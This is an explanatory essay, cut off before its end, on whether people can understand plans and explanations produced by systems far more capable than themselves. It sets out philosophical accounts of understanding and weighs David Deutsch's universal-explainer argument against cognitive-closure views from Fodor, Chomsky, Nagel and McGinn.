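# Whether humans can comprehend explanations from systems far more capable than themselves

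## What it means to understand an explanation or a plan

A system far more capable than humans is one, real or imagined, that finds solutions in its field better than the best human experts do. Chess programs have done so for about two decades. In mathematics, whether humans can understand the explanations such systems give has recently become a practical question. The mathematician Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that by August 2026, sites that collect open problems held dozens of proofs generated by artificial intelligence (AI). No expert had yet volunteered to vouch for many of these proofs, and several of the people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to do so.

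People who cannot follow the reasons for advice need some other basis for accepting or rejecting it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that returns correct answers, such as a vaccine against a new virus, but never gives its reasons. A system that does give reasons raises the different problem of what it means to understand them. Suppose that toxic algae close a reservoir every summer, and the water authority's committee (a hydrologist, a microbiologist, an accountant, a farmer and a lawyer) consults a system far better at solving such problems than any of them. The system returns a plan, meaning a set of steps intended to bring about a stated result, with the reasons for expecting that they will. Over nineteen months, the authority would bubble air through the deep water on certain nights, lower the water level by two metres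 each March, and pay farmers in one of three upstream valleys to stop growing maize. The explanation runs to several hundred pages. A member who reads it and claims to understand it could mean at least six different things.

### Six senses of "understand"

The microbiologist follows the explanation if she sees that each step permits the next, but she can do that without understanding the explanation as a whole. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof so he could write it out quickly in an exam. The student could presumably have named the rule behind any single line, but if he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. Similarly, the microbiologist may see that every equation on page 212 follows from the last and still have no idea what the page is for.

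Understanding why something happens means seeing what brings it about, well enough to say what would change if someone altered a step. The hydrologist understands why the air matters if she can say that, with the compressors off in May, warm water would settle on top of cold and algae would flourish in the still upper layer. She may see all this and still not know whether the plan will work, because the system's figures for this reservoir may be wrong. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) also separates the question of whether evidence supports an explanation from the question of whether people understand it. The philosopher Alison Hills illustrates the difference with a case that Wilkenfeld retells. A student learns from a sound book why Napoleon was a great general, and then her usually reliable history teacher tells her that he was not. Hills argues that if the student ignores the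 teacher, she still understands why he was great, though she arguably no longer knows why. A person's beliefs can also be coherent but false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a self-proclaimed psychic who sees someone trip and believes that he caused the fall.

Checking means getting good reason to believe that a claim is true or that a plan will work, whether or not one understands why. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still use lithium that way, as Heidari and Mohseni note. Clinical trials can show that a treatment works without showing how. In mathematics, checking can be completely separate from understanding. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so no person needs to read it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) argues that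 when people had to read a proof to confirm it, they usually came to understand it too, whereas confirmation by a program gives nobody that understanding.

The committee might try the plan on a small lake and find that it works, but have nobody who can run the compressors. Carrying out a plan takes know-how, some of which is tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully put it into words. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that the abilities involved in understanding why something is so, such as constructing explanations and answering questions, are not practical abilities of this kind.

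People can also carry out a plan, and understand why it works, even if they could not have invented it. A crew can follow a pumping schedule that none of its members could have drawn up. School textbooks, Wilkenfeld observes, now convey most of the important results of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a few principles about supply and demand, and pupils who could never have written the book can work out what a hurricane on the Gulf Coast will do to the price of oil. So the fact that a system is better than people at finding plans does not prove that people cannot understand the plans it finds.

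Being convinced by a plan is also different from understanding it. An engineer who could have designed the scheme herself might still want a trial before believing in it, while the accountant believes in it after ten minutes because it reads well. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that fluent English can make an argument sound persuasive without making it valid. People also judge their own understanding badly. The psychologist Frank Keil found that we often think we understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when we are badly mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites his work alongside Henk de Regt's argument that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Good prose may make this worse. Tao points out that human authors usually leave traces of effort at the hard places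 in a proof, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. A text polished by AI may lack these traces, and so be hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

### Philosophical accounts of understanding why

Most of the philosophical work is about grasping why something is so, or "understanding why". It starts from the observation that a person can know the cause of something and still not understand it. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, describes getting into his car and finding every gauge dead. The mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. Grimm then has excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but no idea how a switch could do that. More testimony of the same kind may not help. A teacher can explain how each part of a proof depends on the others, and a pupil can accept each point on trust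 without seeing how the theorem depends on the parts.

Grimm thinks the missing ability is that of answering "what if things had been different?" questions, an idea he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. Someone who grasps how two things are connected can anticipate how a change in one will change the other. Hills proposes a similar ability, which she calls "cognitive control". In her example, a person learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because modern farming makes animals suffer. That person may still be unable to say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals reared in better conditions. Hills concludes that the person does not yet understand why eating meat is wrong.

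Philosophers disagree about how much ability understanding requires. In one example, a fire chief tells a child that faulty wiring burned down the child's house. Duncan Pritchard denies that the child understands why the house burned, since the child has no conception of how wiring could start a fire. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, replies that a child who sees that the house would not have burned if the wiring had been sound has some understanding, though much less than the chief. Most of us know that onions make our eyes water without knowing about the sulphur compounds, and Grimm thinks it would be odd to say that we understand nothing. If understanding required the chemistry, one could also demand the physics beneath it, and hardly anyone would understand anything.

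*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026) turns this into a formal logic. In the earlier work it builds on, a person *knows why* p if there is some explanation t such that the person knows that t explains p, written ∃t K(t : p). To *understand why* p, the person must also know an explanation of why the first explanation explains p, written ∃t₁∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : p)). Wei's newer system replaces this single step with a series of increasingly strict standards, from a child's "the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around" up to an ideal that meets every standard. Someone who fails a stricter standard can still meet a weaker one. This seems the right way to describe the water committee's position, since its members will understand the plan to some degree and have to ask whether that degree is enough for the decision they face.

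Wilkenfeld instead treats understanding as compression. To remember a long string of alternating 0s and 1s, a person stores the rule and the starting digit rather than every digit. Similarly, a logician who understands a proof remembers its main idea and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the rest when she needs it. One person understands a thing better than another if he or she can generate more of the useful information about it from a smaller accurate description. Wilkenfeld borrows this measure from statistics, where the best hypothesis H for data D minimises L(H) + L(D | H), the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when encoded using the hypothesis.

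The kernel has to be small enough for a person to hold in mind. Wilkenfeld accepts that if the smallest mental state sufficient for understanding something is too complicated for a given person, then it cannot be what we mean when we say that this person understands it. The kernel also has to suit human habits of thought. One can build all of elementary logic from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"), which is economical, but most people can only memorise the result by rote. A system with a larger memory might therefore work from a kernel that no person could hold in mind, or from a short one that no person could unpack.

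Some philosophers doubt that understanding involves any special ability. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities "especially unspecial", since ordinary scientific testing already uses them, and Sullivan argues that plain knowledge needs abilities too. The disagreement affects what we can expect an explanation to achieve. Hills argues that if understanding is a skill, telling people things will rarely pass it on, just as telling people how to play the violin rarely teaches them to play. Grimm objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a latecomer who says "traffic" seems to convey an understanding of the delay in one word. That works because the hearer already has the right conceptual scaffolding. Both sides can agree that a true and well-written explanation will fail if the hearer lacks that scaffolding, and a far more capable system may rely on scaffolding that nobody has.

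Understanding can be tested without first settling the philosophical question of what it is. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988 that the strongest kind of machine learning should produce results that people can learn to use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) develops his idea into a test of whether people who have been taught what a machine found can then solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. Someone who has only memorised a proof, or only liked how an explanation was written, would fail.

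The test need not apply to each committee member individually. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* argues that a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. Heidari and Mohseni likewise allow that a group can understand what no single member does. But they add that the group's understanding is empty if no member has to grasp anything, so the grasp must lie somewhere among the people, and the group as a whole must be able to check and contest the result.

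### What "far more capable" can mean

The gap between the committee and the system may be of several kinds, which call for different remedies. The system may just be faster. If it does in an afternoon what would take a hundred hydrologists ten years, every page may be ordinary hydrology, and the committee needs only more time to read it. The committee can take longer or hire more readers. Neither will help if the plan requires a new decision every minute, because people can then review each decision only after it is made.

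A system's larger memory is harder for people to make up for. Readers may follow every step of an explanation but never hold enough of them in mind at once to see why the whole works. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* reports that AlphaGeometry, a program for solving geometry problems, solved one Olympiad problem in more than a hundred deductions, many of which its makers called "extremely tedious to a human reader". Dividing an explanation among more people does little to help if the reasons it works lie in the connections between its parts.

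A system's greater knowledge creates a more familiar problem, because its explanations may rely on facts people haven't learned. A physician in 1800 would have found a clear and complete account of antibiotics useless until someone taught him that bacteria can cause disease. Teaching could solve this problem, but the amount people would have to learn makes it difficult.

The system may also use concepts for which people have no words. Teaching would then have to supply new ideas as well as new facts, and people disagree about whether it always could. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on proofs found by AI, says that people can presumably still read the recent ones, but it anticipates proofs that nobody could understand in a lifetime. It attributes this difficulty to an alien architecture, the number of separate cases, and the tangled connections among them. Only the first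 is clearly a difficulty about concepts. The other two are difficulties of time and memory, which a longer-lived reader with a better memory might overcome.

Debates about superintelligence often depend on which of two pictures people have in mind. In one, greater capability resembles superhuman chess. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, plays far better than any person, but its games are still recognisably chess, and a strong player can mostly see what the moves are for. In the other, capability outgrows the concepts people would need to recognise an achievement at all. A piece of music might be intricately structured yet sound like static to every human listener. Which picture applies depends partly on the subject matter. A plan made for people has to stay partly intelligible to them, since a city that its residents cannot find their way around has failed as a city. A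 water committee can recognise clean water even if it cannot follow how the plan produces it.

Chess is not entirely on the familiar side, though. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, and some of the forced wins take fifty or more moves that experts cannot explain. There may be no explanation beyond the exhaustive list of possibilities. If so, the list cannot be compressed, in Wilkenfeld's terms, and a more intelligent mind would understand the wins no better than a grandmaster does. A defender of the chess picture can answer that these results come from brute-force search, which soon becomes hopeless in a field as open as drug design. Success there would need ideas, and ideas can be taught. That is plausible for ideas close to our own, but for others it assumes what is in dispute, that humans could learn them.

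### Four views

The physicist David Deutsch and others hold that people can understand anything that can be explained. Some philosophers argue instead that certain true theories need concepts the human mind cannot form, however long it is taught, a limit called cognitive closure. A more modest view is that missing knowledge and the length of an explanation are the main barriers, and that schooling, time and clearer explanation can lower them. Others think that people do not need to understand a plan as long as they can check it.

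## The view that people can understand anything that can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that no explanation is beyond people. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that this "cannot be so" in a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), reproduced in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If he is right, the water committee could in principle understand why any plan works, as long as an explanation exists.

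### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch takes his idea of explanation from the philosopher Karl Popper. The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), in a review also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes an explanation in this sense as a conjecture about how the world is that entails the things we want explained. A good explanation is hard to change while still explaining the same things. The Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Persephone goes down to the underworld is a poor explanation, since some other god's journey would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good one because it also requires Australia to have summer while Greece has winter.

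The argument begins with the claim that everything in the world has an explanation of this kind. Deutsch regards the alternative as an appeal to the supernatural. He says that if we accepted a realm that only superhumans could explain, we need never have given up the myth of Persephone as an explanation of the seasons.

Past a certain threshold, a computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch uses his washing machine as an example. Fifty years ago its electronics could only have run a washing machine, but now it contains a general-purpose chip, because programming one is cheaper than designing a special circuit. Deutsch thinks the human brain is also past the threshold. If so, another mind's hardware could be better than ours only in speed or memory, and we can add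 to both. People have done so for centuries with pencil and paper, and Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* (2022), Deutsch argues that a special organ in an alien brain would not give aliens ideas that humans could never have. He compares this to the case of a person born without the part of the brain that lets people feel love. That part works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it, and the person would then feel love. A device could do the job of an organ for alien physics in the same way.

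The last step moves from brains to people, with Deutsch's claim that a person is a "universal explainer", able to create explanations of anything that has one, and that no higher kind of mind is possible. On his view, a true artificial intelligence would also be a universal explainer, so it would differ from us only in speed and memory. He is more tentative here than his reply to Rees suggests. He calls it a guess that every such AI would be a person, and accepts that other levels of universality are conceivable, though he knows of no plausible argument for them.

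The appeal to the supernatural seems to me the weakest part of Deutsch's argument. Something can have a natural explanation that some kinds of mind will never grasp, just as chimpanzees will never grasp quantum theory. Deutsch has to reply that humans have crossed a threshold for explaining things and chimpanzees have not, so his argument depends on that threshold existing and on there being no higher one.

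He did make a good point when he told Patel that anyone who says something is impossible owes an explanation of why. Mathematicians have met this standard by proving that some mathematical questions are undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer them. Undecidability need not stop us from understanding nature. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function f(x), we could write the function down and study its properties, although we could not always calculate its value. We would lose some predictions but keep much of our understanding. Still, we may have limits that no one has proved.

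### Running a program and understanding it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces text by doing arithmetic. A clerk with a printout of the model's numbers and unlimited paper and time could do the same arithmetic by hand. If each word takes 100 billion operations, the clerk, doing one operation a second without sleep, would need about 3,200 years per word and about 320 million years for a 100,000-word plan about algae. The clerk would learn nothing about algae from the arithmetic and would have to read the finished plan, as anyone else could.

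Even if the clerk could do 100 billion operations a second, enough to produce words at the pace of slow dictation, the sums would be as uninformative as before. So a person can have all the speed and memory needed to run a program and still lack whatever understanding requires.

The philosopher John Searle made a related point. He imagined a person in a room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that the person still doesn't understand it. Einstein's pencil was useful because the important results went back into his head, where he could reason with them.

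Deutsch distinguishes running a program from understanding something. He told the psychologist Steven Pinker, in the dialogue that Walker hosted, that a universal computer mainly lacks knowledge. Someone can program it to speak any language, but the hard part is creating the knowledge to write the program. Computational universality means that a brain could run whatever program amounts to understanding the reservoir plan. Explanatory universality means that a person could also arrive at that program, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. The clerk has only run a program, and has done so on paper rather than in the brain.

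This clears Deutsch of the confusion, but it leaves his conclusion with less support. Computational universality is an established part of the theory of computing, but explanatory universality is a conjecture that does not follow from it. The chip in a washing machine could run a chess program, but it will never write one. Similarly, the committee's brains might be able to hold an understanding of the plan even if the members had no way to reach it from what they now believe. Another commenter in the forum discussion adds that we can't check the conjecture by looking for exceptions, because no human could give an example of an idea that no human can think of.

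One of Deutsch's examples shows that the hardware half of the argument guarantees little. He told Patel that an ape could probably be given a fully human intellect through intricate changes to its neurons. In that sense of "can", an ape can understand quantum theory. People who ask whether they can understand a machine's plan usually mean without such drastic changes to their brains.

### The step from chimpanzee to human

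Some people on internet forums about AI defend a weaker version of the view, which does not rely on a theory of explanation and instead compares what whole civilisations can do. They point out that humans fly aircraft and launch rockets, which chimpanzees would never manage however long they had. They argue that it is hard to name anything useful a superintelligence could do that human civilisation could not also do before the end of the universe, though the superintelligence would do it sooner and with less effort.

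This claim is about solving problems, so it does not imply that anyone could understand a particular solution. Our failure to name a counterexample is also weak evidence for it, because we would not think of an achievement that we lacked the concepts for. Defenders of the claim answer that people can describe many problems they cannot solve, so we should at least be able to describe the ones that are beyond us. That seems right for practical aims such as clean water, but less convincing for the ideas a solution might use.

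In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a bad guide to the gap between humans and machines, because the earlier step cannot be repeated. Humans acquired technology that each generation builds on and a symbolic language that can express complex concepts, while chimpanzees have neither. Vinding calls these differences "zero-to-one". For example, we can make our physics more accurate, but we can't go from having no physics to having some again.

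Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's response to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas our sciences of mind apply to many possible kinds of mind. Vinding also quotes the author Ramez Naam, who imagines a computer built around a star. People can already work out how much such a computer could compute over the star's lifetime, and why messages between several such computers would be slow.

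These are good reasons to doubt that a far more capable system would be a complete mystery to us, but the knowledge they describe is very general. The water committee knows that any plan must obey the conservation of energy, but it may still not know why farmers in only one of the three valleys have to stop growing maize.

A species can go from no language to some language only once, but a comparable step may remain, because there may be other abilities that humans lack entirely. A chimpanzee that could compare itself with an ant might have concluded that no important steps remained. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that none remain for us, because natural selection can no longer favour greater intelligence once a species has language. Even if that is true, it limits only evolution, and engineers do not have to rely on natural selection to create greater intelligence.

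Vinding thinks that early humans probably had about the same potential as we do to learn science and mathematics, but could not learn them because no surrounding culture could teach them. So for thousands of years, people with brains much like ours could not understand what many schoolchildren now understand. We could be in the same position relative to a far more capable system, which complicates the optimistic view.

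Vinding also argues from chess. On the Elo scale, which predicts results between players, a beginner scores around 300 and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Estimates available when Vinding wrote put perfect play at about 3600, so the best human was much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. This is evidence against the idea that all humans are crowded together at the bottom of a long scale. But Elo ratings measure results rather than understanding, and a player who loses nearly every game may still understand the winning moves.

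### People who do not learn quantum theory

Patel's main objection, in his essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, is that people differ greatly in what they learn, which is puzzling if everyone is a universal explainer. When he put this to Deutsch in the interview, he said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, or could have invented it.

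Deutsch accepted that brain damage would prevent some people from understanding. But when so many people fail to understand, he said, the cause is "definitely software", meaning ideas and habits that people have acquired, or were born with but can change. He compared these people to his fellow writer Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had no wish to learn a new language until they had to emigrate, and then they learned one quickly. Wanting to learn may not be enough, though. Deutsch said that someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn much of a new culture before quantum computing made sense.

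Patel found this hard to believe. People who do badly on literacy tests also tend to have worse-paid jobs, and it would be odd for them to choose both. He added that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which is easy to explain if intelligence depends on inherited hardware. Deutsch replied that parents might respond, without realising it, to some trait that the twins share, and that their treatment of the child might be what affects IQ. Patel objected that no researcher has identified such a trait. (Patel's own account, which attributes intelligence to hardware and scale, has difficulties too, and *Episode 54*, a podcast episode on the dispute, credits him with admitting it.)

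Patel makes the stronger argument here. Deutsch said in the same answer that we don't know enough about the brain yet, which is hard to reconcile with "definitely". But the twin studies can't show that anyone has a limit on what they can understand. As Pinker explains in the dialogue with Walker, heritability measures how much of the variation within a group genetic differences account for, not how a particular person came to have a new idea. People might inherit differences in how quickly they learn even if all of them could learn quantum theory eventually. *Episode 53*, an earlier episode of the podcast, reports that Hall takes universality to mean that everyone has an equal capacity to learn. The twin studies are a serious problem for that stronger claim if "capacity" includes speed.

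It is hard to say what would count against Deutsch's version. If someone studied quantum theory for forty years and failed, Deutsch could say that the person lacked interest or did not yet have the right background ideas. He told Patel that no experiment could refute the view that all interesting problems are soluble, because it is a philosophical theory. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* objects that the idea of a universal explainer does make an empirical prediction, that only people will ever produce an open-ended series of explanations.

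Recent AI proofs of open problems make that prediction look doubtful, unless Deutsch counts the systems as people or denies that their proofs are explanations. When he spoke to Pinker, he saw no sign of an AI that was a person, and in July 2026 he spoke at a discussion on the limitations of language models in the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme. If present systems do not create explanations, his argument does not show that people can understand what those systems find. For example, a system might find a plan by brute-force search, as computers did with chess endgames, without producing an explanation.

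### Working memory and time

Perhaps the most serious practical objection concerns working memory, the little that a person can keep in mind at once. One participant in an online discussion described recovering from a stroke that had damaged their working memory. Simple problems were still easy, but even a second level of indirection made a problem impossible to track. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests how a difference in the amount of working memory could become a difference in what someone can understand. A critic in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says the same of people in general, arguing that if our limits restrict which theories we can entertain, it matters little that they are limits of size.

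The same stroke survivor also provides evidence for the other side. About two weeks into the recovery, they reinvented list-making and suddenly felt much more intelligent. Notation can help anyone in this way. Few people can multiply 347 by 86 in their heads, but on paper they can work out 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, and add the two to get 29,842. Because the digits are written down, the person only has to remember why 86 can be split into 80 and 6, and that reason is short enough to keep in mind.

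Notation helps less if a plan works only because several thousand facts about the valleys happen to fit together. A computer can store the facts, but in Wilkenfeld's terms they may not compress into anything a person can hold in mind. Deutsch's argument does not rule this out, because even if everything has an explanation, some things may have no short one.

Deutsch's remaining answer is to enlarge the mind. A commenter in the forum discussion agrees that he might come to understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to his brain until he regarded it as part of himself. But he says this future self could not necessarily explain it to his present self. He compares this to telling himself in kindergarten how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductors. The child could have learned to carry out each logical operation, but would have had no idea what any of it was for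 and could not have worked it out again after forgetting it.

Deutsch deliberately sets aside a different kind of limit, which is time. He told Patel that there are route-planning problems we could not solve within the age of the universe, and that understanding computational universality requires separating what a computer can do in principle from the time and memory it has. That separation is reasonable in the theory of computing, but in practice it means that his view, if correct, shows that understanding is possible and gives no estimate of when anyone will reach it. He accepts this, saying that unlimited horizons do not guarantee "that we won't start declining tomorrow". If the water committee has to decide by March, its members could agree with everything Deutsch says and still have to vote on a plan that none of them understands.

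## The view that some explanations are closed to the human mind

Philosophers who believe in cognitive closure deny Deutsch's claim that people could eventually understand any plan that has an explanation. A dog will never understand prime numbers however patiently someone teaches it, and they see no reason why the human brain, which also evolved, should be free of such gaps. If the plan for the reservoir relied on a concept that humans cannot form, the water committee could study it for centuries and still not see why it works.

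### Limits that any mind would have

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that every mind must have limits. Vlerick (2014) sets out his reasoning in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. Bricks have no beliefs and learn nothing because they lack the internal structure that thinking requires. Anything that thinks must have such a structure, and Fodor found it hard to see how a structure could make some thoughts possible without ruling out others. He concluded that there are truths humans cannot think. His argument does not depend on how a mind came about, though writers often group it with arguments from evolution. It would apply equally to a far more capable system, which would also be unable to think some truths.

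The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion by comparing science with language. He holds that children are born with a grammar that fits every human language, so a species with a different inborn grammar might speak languages that no human child could learn. He suggests that humans likewise have a "science forming faculty" that puts some theories within our reach and others beyond it. He therefore divides open questions into problems, which humans could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they could not. How parents pass on traits to their children was a problem, and the discovery of the structure of DNA solved it. Some of today's open questions may be mysteries, but Chomsky does not think anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries.

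Vlerick accepts that the structure of the mind limits how we can think about things, but denies that it must limit which things we can think about. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One gives a point's position as two numbers, like a map reference. The other divides the space into frames, picks the frame that contains the point, divides that frame, and so on. Each may be unable to use the other's method, yet both can locate the same point as precisely as they like. In the same way, an alien theory of algae might have a human equivalent. This reveals a gap in Fodor's and Chomsky's arguments, but it doesn't show that every theory has a human equivalent. Vlerick allows that some aspects of the world may be beyond us.

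In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel attacks the idea that people like us could conceive of whatever exists. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states this idea more exactly: if something exists, then someone with mental capacities roughly equal to ours could conceive that it exists. Nagel asks us to imagine a world where everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. These people can talk, and they learn a good deal about the world, but they will never understand the theory of relativity. If one of them argued that nothing exists beyond what people like them could conceive, the argument would sound reasonable to the others, but its conclusion would be false. Nagel thinks we may be in the same position.

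His example shows that a mind can have gaps without noticing them, but it doesn't show that ours has any. Deutsch could reply that we have crossed his threshold and the people in the example have not, but they might believe they had crossed it too.

### McGinn on consciousness and the brain

The philosopher Colin McGinn goes further and names a question he thinks is closed to us: how the brain produces consciousness. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind M as cognitively closed to a property P, or a theory T, if M's ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of P or an understanding of T. Closure is usually relative to the type of mind, so arithmetic is closed to armadillos but open to us. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it. Electrons, for example, exist even though monkeys have no concept of them.

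McGinn illustrates the definition with a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought all human minds did. Such a mind would never form the idea of an atom. It might still notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder when heated, but this would puzzle it forever, even though the explanation is ordinary. McGinn believes consciousness puzzles us in the same way.

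McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains consciousness, and asks how we might discover it. Through introspection we learn what pain is like, but not how it depends on the brain. When we look at the brain, we see things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make the connection intelligible. We might instead infer P from what we observe, as people arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining something like a visible object but much smaller. McGinn replies that inference never takes us far enough from the evidence. He argues that physical observations need only physical concepts to explain them, so we would never have a reason to introduce P.

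McGinn also argues that a complete theory of how brains produce experiences would explain what a bat experiences when it navigates by echo. To understand that part of the theory, we would need a concept of the bat's experience, which he thinks only a creature with such experiences can form. He concludes that the complete theory is closed to us. He says greater general intelligence would not help, because the obstacle is the type of problem rather than its size, and the theory might even be quite simple.

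The argument is weakest where McGinn treats introspection and observation separately. Neuroscientists ask people what they are feeling while measuring their brain activity, and a good theory would have to explain both sets of evidence together. McGinn allows that people can understand how things they know through different faculties are connected. He gives little reason to think that trying to explain both sets of evidence could never lead to a new concept.

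### Whether a true theory has to make intuitive sense

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, raise a different objection, that McGinn confuses two conditions. Representational closure means that humans could never, even in principle, produce the true theory of something. Psychological closure means that they could never grasp that theory intuitively, even if they had it. McGinn needs to show representational closure, but Vlerick and Boudry think all his evidence concerns psychological closure. McGinn writes that the "head spins" and that it is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of consciousness arising from matter. These phrases describe how it feels to think about the question, and science may still be able to answer it.

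Vlerick and Boudry argue that a sense of understanding is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a true theory. Astronomers once easily grasped Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, but it was false. Quantum mechanics is the opposite case. It allows a particle to be in a superposition, which Vlerick and Boudry describe as being in two locations at the same time. Perhaps nobody will ever find that intuitive, but physicists can still use the Schrödinger equation to describe accurately how such particles behave. If the theory is broadly correct, physicists have represented this part of the world without an intuitive grasp of it. A future theory of consciousness might be true and baffling in the same way.

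Explanations that seem absurd at first can also become intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley's observation that people once found it just as absurd that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. They argue only that McGinn's argument fails to show that anything is closed to the human mind, without claiming that nothing is.

Their criticism fits the passages they quote from McGinn's 1993 book better than it fits his 1989 paper, whose main argument is about where concepts come from. In that paper he also considered whether we might have the answer and still feel mystified. He imagined God offering us P "on a plate", and doubted that we would remain puzzled. A far more capable system might one day do something similar by printing out a true theory that no human could have produced, and people would then need to find out whether they could understand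 it.

### Tools, notation and groups

Arguments for closure tend to consider one brain working alone. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue that this is a mistake. Humans cannot see X-rays, but film turns them into images we can see. Writing, mathematics and other people extend our minds in a similar way. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was discovered, but the scientific community does. Vlerick compares ignoring such help to judging what a crane can lift by the strength of its operator.

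Mathematicians can use notation to describe precisely some objects that they probably cannot picture. Boudry and colleagues give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Its edges can be counted with the same rule that works for a cube. Sliding a square at right angles to its surface makes a cube. The cube has two copies of the square's 4 edges, plus a new edge traced by each of the square's 4 corners, so it has 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 edges. Sliding the cube, which has 8 corners, in a fourth direction makes a tesseract with 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

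Boudry and colleagues also imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans would never understand the curvature of space-time because they had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. Human biology has not changed significantly since then, yet the report would have been wrong. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls a question closed must show that no possible combination of tools would help, including tools nobody has invented yet. If there are limits, they expect progress to become slower and harder without ever coming to a definite stop.

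This would be hard for a pessimist to show, but an optimist would find it just as hard to show that some tool will work for every true theory. The history of science makes it reasonable to keep trying to answer any particular question. That may be enough for Boudry and colleagues, since they accept that people may never fully comprehend some theories.

A defender of closure can also reply that humans might have a theory without understanding it. Boudry and colleagues accept the distinction but say this weaker claim is far less interesting, because the situation is already familiar from modern physics. For people who have to decide whether to adopt a plan, however, it is the important claim.

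Quantum mechanics may also be a misleading example, because physicists do understand it in an important sense. Boudry and colleagues report that experts can often tell that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why, and often know what sort of result to expect before doing a detailed calculation. So experts can anticipate how a change in one thing will affect another, which is the ability Grimm associates with understanding why. But they lack a picture of what the theory describes. People who received a theory from a far more capable system might lack both the picture and the ability to anticipate results. They could enter measurements and read off correct predictions with no idea what the symbols stood for. Vlerick points out that humans cannot fly by flapping their arms but can fly in aeroplanes, though most passengers could not explain what keeps the plane up.

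### Whether human language and mathematics are too narrow

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that our tools have given us any wholly new kinds of thought. He points out that every mathematical proof is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite set, just as "1 + 1 = 2" is a sequence of five symbols. Human conversation has the same form, and he thinks it developed for purposes such as boasting round a campfire after a hunt. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this form could also express everything about physical reality. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also believe that its trails could express everything.

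Wolpert draws a similar lesson from category theory, which describes almost every branch of mathematics in terms of objects and the connections between them. He suggests that this simplicity, which many mathematicians find beautiful, may only reflect the simple minds of the creatures who made the mathematics. He wonders what mathematics would be like if proofs could be infinitely long, or if their steps formed a continuous curve instead of a list. Logicians already study some systems with infinitely long sentences, but they do so in finite sentences, so Wolpert thinks they can refer to such mathematics without being able to think in it.

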